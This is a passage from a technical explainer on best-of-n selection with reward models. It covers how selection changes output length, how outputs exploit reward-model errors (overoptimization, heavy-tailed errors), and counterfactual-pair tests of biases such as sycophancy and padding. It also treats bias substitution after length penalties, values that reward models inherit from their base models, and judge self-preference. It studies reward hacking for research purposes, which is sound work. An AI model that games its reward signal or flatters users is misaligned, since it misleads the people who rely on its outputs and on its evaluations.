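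To learn why selection made answers longer, the developer could compare candidates that are equally correct and complete but differ in length, and score answers that have been rewritten twice.

| Observation | Source of the length |
|---|---|
| The candidates are long, and the winners are no longer than the average candidate. | The generator. If the candidates are all about equally long, the selector may still have a hidden preference. |
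| The winners are longer than the average candidate. The selector also favours the longer of two equally good candidates, and lengthening an answer raises its score. | Selection adds length, and the selector rewards length itself. |
| The winners are longer than the average candidate, but the selector doesn't favour the longer of two equally good candidates, and lengthening an answer has no effect on its score. | Selection adds length because the selector rewards something that longer answers tend to have, such as correctness. |
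| The outputs are long, but the winners are shorter than the average candidate. | The generator. Selection is making the outputs shorter, and removing the selector would make them longer. |

In the worked example, a selector that ignored length would bring the average down only to 300 tokens. Reaching 200 would require its scores to have a correlation of about −0.7 with length, which would leave much less room to select for quality. Penalising length may also have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards others. The developer would probably do better to train the generator to write shorter answers and then measure the covariance again, because the spread of candidate lengths may have changed.

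## How does exploitation of the reward model change what the outputs reveal?

Reward-model exploitation occurs when an answer wins because the selector's score for it is wrong. For example, favouring long answers is a fault in a selector only when the longer answers aren't better. When exploitation occurs, the final outputs reflect both the selector's errors and the standard its developers intended, and the outputs alone don't show which features come from which source.

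### An exploit needs both parts

Best-of-n returns an exploited output only if the generator proposes the answer and the selector overrates it. In the earlier example, the reward model gives its top score to an answer that names Zuma but includes a caveat. If the generator writes this answer with probability p, best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in 1,000, the answer makes up 1.6% of the outputs at n = 16 and 63% at n = 1,000. If another generator writes it once in a million answers, the same selector returns it only 0.1% of the time at n = 1,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that finding a rare exploit depends on its probability under the generator and on the number of draws.

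Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an extreme example of a weakness in a selector that no realistic number of outputs would reveal. They searched for token strings that would get high scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. Their best string scored 2.24, while answers from the language model Llama 7B-chat averaged 0.33. But the probability of Llama generating that string was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so a best-of-n system would need around 10⁵⁸² draws to find it.

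Developers can remove an exploit by correcting the selector's score or by training the generator not to write the answer that exploits it, so it makes little sense to single out one part as the cause. An investigator can still measure how often the generator proposes the answer and how far the selector overrates it.

### Proxy score as gold reward plus error

The simplest model of an imperfect selector is

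$$\text{proxy score} = \text{gold reward} + \text{error},$$

where the error is independent of the gold reward. Suppose both are normally distributed across the generator's answers, with a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so the proxy score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. At n = 16, the winner's average lead of 1.77 standard deviations is therefore 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 points.

The gold reward and the error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so they also contribute equally to the winner's lead. The winner's gold reward is 1.25 above average, and the other 1.25 of its lead is error. If the system could select by gold reward directly, the winner's gold reward would be 1.77 above average.

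With other spreads, the share of the apparent gain that is real is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same calculation to AI systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the one with the best measured result. It notes that the formula matches the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

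The fraction of the proxy improvement that is real doesn't depend on n, so stronger selection always helps under this model. With equal spreads, that fraction is half. At n = 1,000, the winner's proxy score is about 4.6 above average and its gold reward is about 2.3 above average.

### What changes when errors have heavy tails

The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose half of the generator's answers are good, with a gold reward of 1, and half are bad, with a gold reward of 0. If an answer scores 10, either it is good and the error was 9, or it is bad and the error was 10. The odds that it is good are therefore the likelihood of an error of 9 divided by the likelihood of an error of 10. The table shows the probability that a high-scoring answer is good under four assumptions about the errors.

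| Errors | Good, if the score is 4 | Good, if the score is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 97% | 99.99% |
| Laplace (each extra point of error is e times less likely) | 73% | 73% |
| Heavy-tailed (likelihood falls as the cube of the error's size) | 70% | 58% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones | 14% | Below 0.01% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than one of 9 that a very high score is strong evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, an error of 9 is e times as likely as one of 10, and this ratio stays the same for larger errors, so selecting for a very high score is equivalent to exponentially tilting the generator by the gold reward with β = 1. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 10 is nearly as likely as one of 9, so a very high score is almost no evidence of quality.

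In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusions for best-of-n when the gold reward is bounded. As n grows, the winner's quality keeps improving with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to the generator's average with heavy-tailed errors. They also show that even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than a random choice if the errors vary most among bad answers, as in the table's last row. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for a system that accepts any answer that scores above a cutoff. If the errors are independent of the gold reward and have much heavier tails, the average gold reward of accepted answers falls back to the generator's average as the cutoff rises.

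The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to produce light-tailed scores. Starling's scores for 16,000 Llama answers were roughly normal, as were a small OpenAssistant reward model's scores for random strings. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

Their doubt seems justified. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used what appears to be the same OpenAssistant model to pick the best of 8,192 answers to school mathematics problems. For each of the four generators they tried, the selected answers were 3% to 12% less accurate, in relative terms, than the generator's ordinary answers, a drop that independent, light-tailed errors could not have caused.

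### How far selection can go before quality falls

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They could then select answers with a proxy and measure the gold reward exactly.

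As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the generator, the gain in gold reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where α and β depend on the proxy and β is not the tilting strength. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton proposed the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly.

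Independent normal errors can't explain a fall in gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after longer answers stop being better.

Their formula didn't say how the safe amount of selection depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ:

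$$\text{gain in gold reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

K is the KL divergence from the generator, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term appears because M comparisons include at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about the rest. The gain can't exceed the expected lead of the best relevant answer among those 2M. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving the outputs further from the generator can't be expected to improve them.

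To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, each trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The peak therefore rises slowly with more data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises its square root by only 41%.

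The experiment supports the part of the law about data, but it can't determine the exact formula. Each curve was fitted to only ten trained models, and for the smallest proxy, plain log M fit almost as well as √log M, explaining 99.0% of the variation. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the two larger proxies. The theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but in the experiment they weren't, so the pattern may hold more generally than the proof shows.

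### What exploited outputs show about the selector

Heavy selection shows how the selector ranks extreme answers, which may differ greatly from how it ranks ordinary ones. Suppose the selector ranks every answer correctly except the Zuma answer with a caveat, which the generator writes once in 1,000 times and the selector always ranks first. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain that answer. If it is of average quality, the selector is wrong about half of those pairs, so it is 99.9% accurate overall. Yet at n = 1,000, that answer makes up 63% of the outputs. Those outputs would suggest that the selector rewards little except caveats, even though it is nearly perfect on random pairs.

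This gap can grow in proportion to n, because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as common. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this fact to show that if the selector and the gold standard disagree on a fraction ε of random pairs, they disagree on at most a fraction nε of pairs that match a selected answer with a random one. In the Zuma example, ε is 0.001, so at n = 1,000 the bound allows complete disagreement.

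Whether best-of-n is still a good method depends on how one measures quality. Huang and colleagues proved that even with the ideal n, it can fall well short of the best achievable average gold reward. Sriraman and Block instead use the win rate under the gold standard, and prove that no method that samples and scores answers can do much better in the worst case than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. A slightly worse answer and a disastrous one lower the win rate equally, so the newer result is less reassuring where rare disasters matter. If answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree.

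Sriraman and Block also propose a safer rule, which draws many answers and returns a random one from the top fraction. With 1,600 draws, ordinary best-of-n would return the Zuma exploit 80% of the time, while choosing at random from the top 100 would return it only 1.6% of the time. This rule also hides the fault from an investigator, because it makes the exploit 16 times as common as in a single draw, the same increase as for every other answer that reliably makes the top 100.

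Comparing the system with its generator recovers the proxy reward, including its errors. In the example with equal normal spreads, even a perfect reconstruction of the selector's scores would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the gold reward. Contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, the method in Beigi and colleagues' *IR3*, would correctly give an exploit a high reward because the selector did, but you couldn't tell from the recovered scores that the selector's preference was a mistake.

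### The same selector with another generator

Exploitation that is obvious with one generator may be absent with another. The table shows results from Huang and colleagues on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. Each figure is the relative change in a generator's accuracy when a reward model picks the best of 8,192 answers.

| Generator | OpenAssistant reward model | Llama-based reward model |
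|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +3% | +42% |
| Phi-3-Small | −5% | +20% |
| Mistral-7B | −20% | +133% |

An investigator who tested the OpenAssistant reward model only with Phi-3-Mini would find no sign of exploitation on these problems. With Mistral-7B, selecting answers with the same reward model greatly reduced accuracy. The standard errors for these two figures are about 4 and 8 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though its exact size is uncertain. Relative changes also look larger for a generator that starts with low accuracy. The second column shows that Mistral-7B often wrote correct answers that a better selector could have found.

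The choice of generator may matter less when the generators being compared are similar. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared two generators from the same family, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two generators trained in the same way probably produce similar exploits.

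Finding no selector errors with one generator is therefore weak evidence that the selector is sound. Testing the selector directly on constructed answers can expose errors that the current generator never triggers. Revision loops add another risk because a reviser can change an answer to exploit a critic's errors, rather than having to sample an exploit by chance.

### Can varying n reveal exploitation?

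A developer can easily run the same system at several values of n, but the proxy scores won't show whether the selector is being exploited, because they rise with n whether or not the answers improve. A feature that becomes common only at large n may be an exploit, but it may also be an excellent answer that the generator rarely writes. If the generator finds an elegant proof once in 1,000 attempts and the selector rightly ranks it first, the proof makes up 1.6% of outputs at n = 16 and 63% at n = 1,000. Telling the proof from an exploit requires an outside standard of quality, such as human judgments, tests with known answers, or a stronger model.

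With such a standard, varying n becomes informative. Let g(u) be the average gold reward of answers at percentile u of the selector's ranking. The average gold reward of the outputs is then

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\; n\,u^{n-1}\, du.$$

The factor nuⁿ⁻¹ is the best-of-n ratio from earlier, which moves weight towards the highest-ranked answers as n grows. If g never falls, the average can't fall either, so if the average declines as n grows, some higher-ranked answers must be worse than lower-ranked ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues propose estimating g from candidates that have both proxy and gold scores, to identify in advance which values of n are at risk. In their tests with checkable answers, such failures near the top were rare, and all occurred in code generation.

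We can conclude much less when quality does not decline. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, quality keeps rising as n grows, even though half of the apparent gain is error. Average quality over many prompts can also rise while quality falls on some of them. Huang and colleagues warn that finding the safe n for each prompt may be impossible in practice.

Khalaf and colleagues use the term *hacking threshold* for the point after which the gold reward falls. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a sample with both proxy and gold scores. In one experiment, they made the proxy disagree with the gold reward only on the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. Once n reached about 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned β gave a gold reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues likewise found that soft selection helps most when the proxy is poor.

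The algorithm relies on a theorem that the average gold reward has at most one peak or trough as n varies. The theorem fails for some bounded gold rewards, although Khalaf and colleagues state it for all of them. Suppose answers are good if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and bad otherwise. The share of good outputs rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at n = 45, and climbs back to 63% at n = 1,000. A developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the recovery, and one who tested only n = 3 and n = 1,000 would miss the drop between them. The theorem holds if g itself has only one peak or trough.

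Gold labels are most useful near the top of the ranking. At n = 1,000, 63% of winners come from the top 0.1% of the generator's answers, so judging 500 random candidates would probably reveal nothing about those top answers. Judging 500 winners would give a good estimate of their quality, and comparing them with winners at n = 16 would show whether the extra selection helped.

The outside standard can also be wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want, and that reward models tend to have correlated errors. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident wrong answers, those answers will look like improvements in an experiment, and the gold reward may keep rising with n while the answers get worse.

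## Does testing the selector on its own show what it will favour in use?

An investigator who can run the selector can score any answer, including answers the generator would never write, and so can test directly whether a feature such as a bulleted list raises the score. But the result holds for the answers tested, and the selector may favour something different among the answers a particular generator produces.

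### Counterfactual pairs

The main method extends the rewriting tests from length to any feature. It uses *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of an answer that differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. If a version with a list scores higher than one with the same content in prose, the list is probably the reason.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features this way: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and used Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite method to produce two versions of an answer to each, one exaggerating the feature. Four reward models and three language models acting as judges chose between the versions, and three people judged each pair.

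The study's *skew* is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version. Its *miscalibration* is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1%. On average they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness the reward models disagreed on more than half.

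A high skew isn't necessarily a fault. People usually preferred the lists too, so the reward models' miscalibration was lowest for that feature. A skew close to the human one can hide disagreement about individual pairs. The reward models chose sycophantic answers nearly as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority on about 40% of those pairs.

Some of these preferences were already in the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the test pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. As with length, the reward models seem to have turned weak patterns in the data into stronger preferences.

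These tests need careful controls. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven language models as judges, along with eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They sent each original prompt twice to measure how many verdicts changed by chance, then subtracted that share from their results. In one test, they added a note that gave an answer's author a social identity, such as "refugee". The note changed about 3% of a typical decision model's verdicts beyond chance, but a note with the neutral label "software engineer" changed about 4%, so the small effect came from adding a note at all.

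The test result also depends on which answer has the feature. The typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the researchers added a fake citation to the worse answer, but fell to 41% when they added it to the better one. The models penalised the citation both times, but someone who tested only the worse answers might have concluded that citations didn't harm accuracy.

Results for one selector may not apply to a newer one. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five 2026 language models penalised it.

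### RewardExplainer: letting a model propose the features

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small language model, the explainer, to propose what a reward model may be rewarding. The explainer sees a prompt and two answers, and is told which answer the reward model scored higher. It then writes short descriptions of behaviours that could account for the difference in score, such as giving a step-by-step solution.

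A second language model tests each description with two edits. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The description passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Requiring both results gives some protection against a rewriter that improves everything it edits, because such a rewriter would tend to raise the score even when it removes the behaviour.

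The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o's descriptions of 4,825 pairs. It then proposes several descriptions for each of 4,000 pairs, and DPO trains it to prefer passing descriptions to failing ones. On 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' descriptions passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's.

More than half of the descriptions still failed. A pass is also fairly weak evidence, because even a tiny change in the right direction counts. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of the descriptions would pass.

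An edit can also change more than the description mentions. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed behaviour was answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of one answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but the original was muddled about whether cattle have wings, so the edit also made the answer more clearly correct. The opposite edit is better evidence because it left a correct answer correct. It moved the direct statement to the end, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8.

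For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the team grouped the descriptions from 100 pairs into 15 general preferences. Some match real quality, such as breaking a process into steps or correcting a false premise. Others seem to conflict, such as preferring plain answers without digressions and preferring answers that expand into background and wider implications. The model could favour each on different prompts, so a short list of preferences may not predict its choices everywhere.

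To look for biases, He and colleagues kept a description only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference on that pair. From 50 pairs they arrived at six biases in RM-Mistral-7B:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding wording
- repeating the user's details back to them
- covering matters beyond the question
- overly decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

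This filter can still keep harmless preferences. For example, a reward model may be right to reward clear steps in an answer but choose the wrong answer for another reason.

The team then trained the reward model on pairs in which the worse answer showed one of these biases. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the discovered biases added only 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained.

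### Why test pairs can mislead

Skew measures how often a feature raises the score, but not by how much. Suppose half of a generator's answers contain a list, a list adds 0.05 to the score, and scores otherwise follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In every pair of answers that differ only in the list, the one with the list would score higher, so the skew would be 100%. Yet best-of-16 would return an answer with a list only about 52% of the time, because other differences between the candidates nearly always decide the winner.

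The effect in use therefore depends on how close the candidates are. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the changes mainly affected close decisions. The changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that a decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A selector's bias towards lists will matter more when the generator's answers are all about equally good.

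Features also correlate differently in different sets of answers. A rewriter making test pairs can lengthen an answer without adding hedges, but a generator's long answers may nearly always be hedged. A selector that rewards length would then favour hedged answers from that generator, and the test pairs would not show this.

### Reward bias substitution

*Reward Bias Substitution* examines what this means for attempts to remove a bias from a reward model. It calls the fixed set of answers used for testing the *audit distribution*. A feature is *spurious* if it adds no information about the gold reward on that set once the other features are known. The reward model's *reliance* on a feature is the feature's coefficient in the best linear prediction of the model's score from all the features.

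A *single-axis mitigation* is any change to the reward model that reduces its reliance on one spurious feature in the test set. The simplest version subtracts the feature times its coefficient from the score. On the test set, this reduces the reliance on that feature to exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so the modified model is bound to pass a test of that reliance.

Whether the correction helped depends on the outputs. The paper compares the average gold reward and the average of every other spurious feature before and after the change, assuming ideal KL-penalised training, which is the same as tilting. It distinguishes these outcomes:

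- *Successful mitigation*: the gold reward rises and no other spurious feature changes.
- *Contaminated success*: the gold reward rises, but another spurious feature changes.
- *Bias substitution*: another spurious feature changes and the gold reward doesn't rise.
- *Overcorrection*: the gold reward falls and no other spurious feature changes.
- *Silent non-op*: neither the gold reward nor any other spurious feature changes.

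The paper proves that no measurement on a fixed test set can distinguish the first four. The proof uses answers with three normally distributed features, called length, confidence and accuracy here. The gold reward is accuracy alone, but the reward model's score is the sum of all three. In the test set the features are unrelated, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence plus accuracy.

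The effect of this correction depends on the generator. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and β = 1, tilting raises a feature's average by the sum of its covariances with the parts of the score. Removing length from the score therefore subtracts each feature's correlation with length from that feature's average. The table shows four generators that differ only in those correlations.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
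|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers, their gold rewards and their scores before and after the correction are the same in all four rows, so any statistic calculated from them is also the same, including accuracy at ranking pairs and agreement with the gold reward. More test answers wouldn't help, because the outcome depends on the generator and the test set contains no information about the generator.

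The published proof assumes that length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls when the correction removes length. The paper's definition also counts this fall as redirection, which is odd because reducing a spurious feature is usually welcome. The table reverses the sign of the correlation so that confidence rises, and the proof works equally well.

Under best-of-n, correcting one bias can strengthen another, even when the features involved are unrelated. Suppose a selector scores answers on three independent features: length, confidence and accuracy. Removing length from the score leaves average confidence and accuracy unchanged under tilting, but under best-of-16 it raises each from 1.02 to 1.25 standard deviations above the generator's average. Best-of-16 always returns the highest-scoring of 16 answers, so once length no longer counts, confidence and accuracy have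 more influence on which answer is chosen.

The theorem still allows some predictions from stored answers. If the test set consists of the generator's own answers and β is known, an investigator can weight each answer by e^(βr) to estimate what the corrected system would produce. For best-of-n, the investigator can use the percentile weights from earlier instead, so a developer's logged candidate sets can supply the data. The estimate becomes unreliable if the corrected selector favours answers so rare that the logs contain few or none of them.

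A second theorem shows that measuring the outputs before and after the correction is enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, because averages over the outputs define the outcomes. The measurement is difficult in practice because the investigator needs a gold standard and a list of the spurious features to measure. If the list omits confidence, the investigator will miss a shift towards it.

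### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

*Reward Bias Substitution* also reports a reinforcement learning experiment. The team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They trained four models at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | 8-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
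| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have thought the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the harm.

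The paper's explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models favour answers that sound confident. This is plausible, but confidence rose by only 0.04 while trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Shorter answers may have caused some of that loss by giving the model less room to work out an answer. The experiment is clearer evidence that the length penalty reduced accuracy than that confidence replaced length as the feature being rewarded.

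Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, although there was reason to expect it might. The team had analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for model and prompt. A selector that penalised length would therefore tend to favour siding with the poster when choosing among these models' answers.

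The paper then surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning. None had enough published evidence to show that it worked. With five, the gold reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of those the evidence came from the paper's own re-tests. The studies of 12 others measured an improvement in the outputs but did not adequately check whether other spurious features had changed. The studies of the remaining 13 did not measure the change in gold reward on the outputs.

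Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models' miscalibration by retraining them on pairs in which the worse answer exaggerated one of the five features. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. They attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the models had favoured these two features no more than people did. They tested the retrained models on test pairs and a standard benchmark, so we don't know how these models would change a generator's outputs.

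### Testing with more than one generator

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a corrected reward model with at least two generators from different model families, using best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning. Researchers should measure at least the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the outputs. They should also report whether the correction changed the overall scale of the scores, because under tilting a larger scale has the same effect as a larger β.

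The table of four generators shows why testing the selector with only one is not enough. The corrected selector ignores length, yet its outputs are one standard deviation shorter than the generator's average with the second generator and half a standard deviation longer with the fourth. An investigator who saw only one of these systems might wrongly conclude that the selector prefers short answers, or that it prefers long ones.

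"This selector favours short answers" can mean that shortening a given answer raises its score, which depends only on the selector, or that selection makes the outputs shorter, which also depends on the generator. If selection shortens the outputs of two unrelated generators, it is more likely that the selector rewards brevity itself. The evidence is weaker if the generators learned from similar data, because their short answers may share some other feature that the selector rewards. If selection shortens one generator's outputs and lengthens the other's, the investigator can look for features that correlate with length in each, then use counterfactual pairs to test which of them the selector rewards.

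## What if the generator and selector share an origin or were trained on each other?

The generator and selector are often related. Developers build both from pretrained language models, sometimes the same one, and may have trained the generator on an earlier selector's judgments. A tendency that appears in both may then have a single source, and a selector's influence can remain in the generator's outputs after the developer removes the selector.

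### Values that reward models inherit

Because a reward model starts out as a pretrained language model, it could keep some of that model's tendencies. Christian and colleagues looked for such tendencies in ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma and six on Meta's Llama.

Researchers used a method called *exhaustive token search*, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to a short question. This finds the highest-scoring one-token answer. When the question was to name the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

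To see whether this was a general pattern, the team used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into *agency* (individual goals, such as success and ability) and *communion* (relationships, such as love and friendship). They scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the scores depended on the question as well as the words. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43.

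The contrast is relative, since the ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words, on average, for both groups of models. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based ones averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

This comparison alone can't show that the base model is the cause. For instance, three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. But Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma language models give to these words, before and after instruction tuning. With the mixture-weighted log-ratio, the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" appeared in all 21 pairings of models from the two families and generally grew with model size.

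Controlled training runs are better evidence of cause. The team trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. Other runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different dataset. The source of the data made little difference. More data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to close most of it.

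Even that wasn't always enough. A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two after 106,000 pairs. Two published reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's biases too.

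These results show that a reward model's preferences needn't come from its annotators. But the tests used one-word answers to abstract questions, which are very different from ordinary chat, so they don't measure how much inherited values affect the choice between two long answers.

Suppose a Llama-based generator answers "Freedom" 60% of the time and "Love" 40%. Best-of-4 returns "Freedom" 97% of the time if the selector always ranks it first, and 13% of the time if the selector always ranks "Love" first. Comparing each system with its generator measures the selector's effect correctly, even if the generator and selector share an origin. But if a Llama-based reward model also favours "Freedom", a developer might conclude from the agreement that the generator has learned what people like, when both models may have inherited the tendency from the same pretraining.

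### Do judges favour their own family's answers?

Language models acting as judges may also favour their own text or text from models in the same family, a tendency known as *self-preference*. In an ordinary best-of-n system, a fixed bonus for the generator's text would not change the winner, because one generator writes every candidate and all the scores would rise equally. The bonus matters when candidates come from several models or when a judge compares finished systems.

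Self-preference is easy to confuse with accurate judgment, because a judge's own answers may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by subtracting gold judgments of an answer's quality from the judge's score. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the answers fixed and changes the judge. Judges from four model families compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 194 prompts. No judge saw its own answers, but each saw answers from other models in its family.

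The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won. A comparison counts as half a win if swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's verdict. The last column shows the more obvious measure, how much more often a judge chose its own family than it chose the others.

| Family | Wins with its own family's judge | Average wins with the other three judges | Difference | Own judge's preference for it over other families |
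|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Gemma | 54% | 46% | 8 points | 6 points |
| Llama | 54% | 51% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Yi | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 0 points |

With the answers held fixed, the Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally. By the obvious measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks neutral, because every judge rated Qwen's answers well and Yi's poorly.

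The average effect was 6.7 percentage points. It didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts on 248 of the pairs, but the annotators often disagreed, so small differences in quality could remain. The true preference may be larger than the table shows, because 55% of verdicts reversed when the order changed and were counted as ties.

Some judges don't consistently favor their own family. Using the same kind of comparison, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a large Qwen judge 2.8 points harsher on its own family than other judges were. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for either judge's own family when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 graded explanations of how neural networks work. Family preference therefore has to be measured for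 each judge and task.

A judge may prefer its own answers largely because the question is hard for it. A model that got a question wrong is also likely to judge answers to it badly, and may pick its own wrong answer by mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks both equally often, it isn't favouring its own answers.

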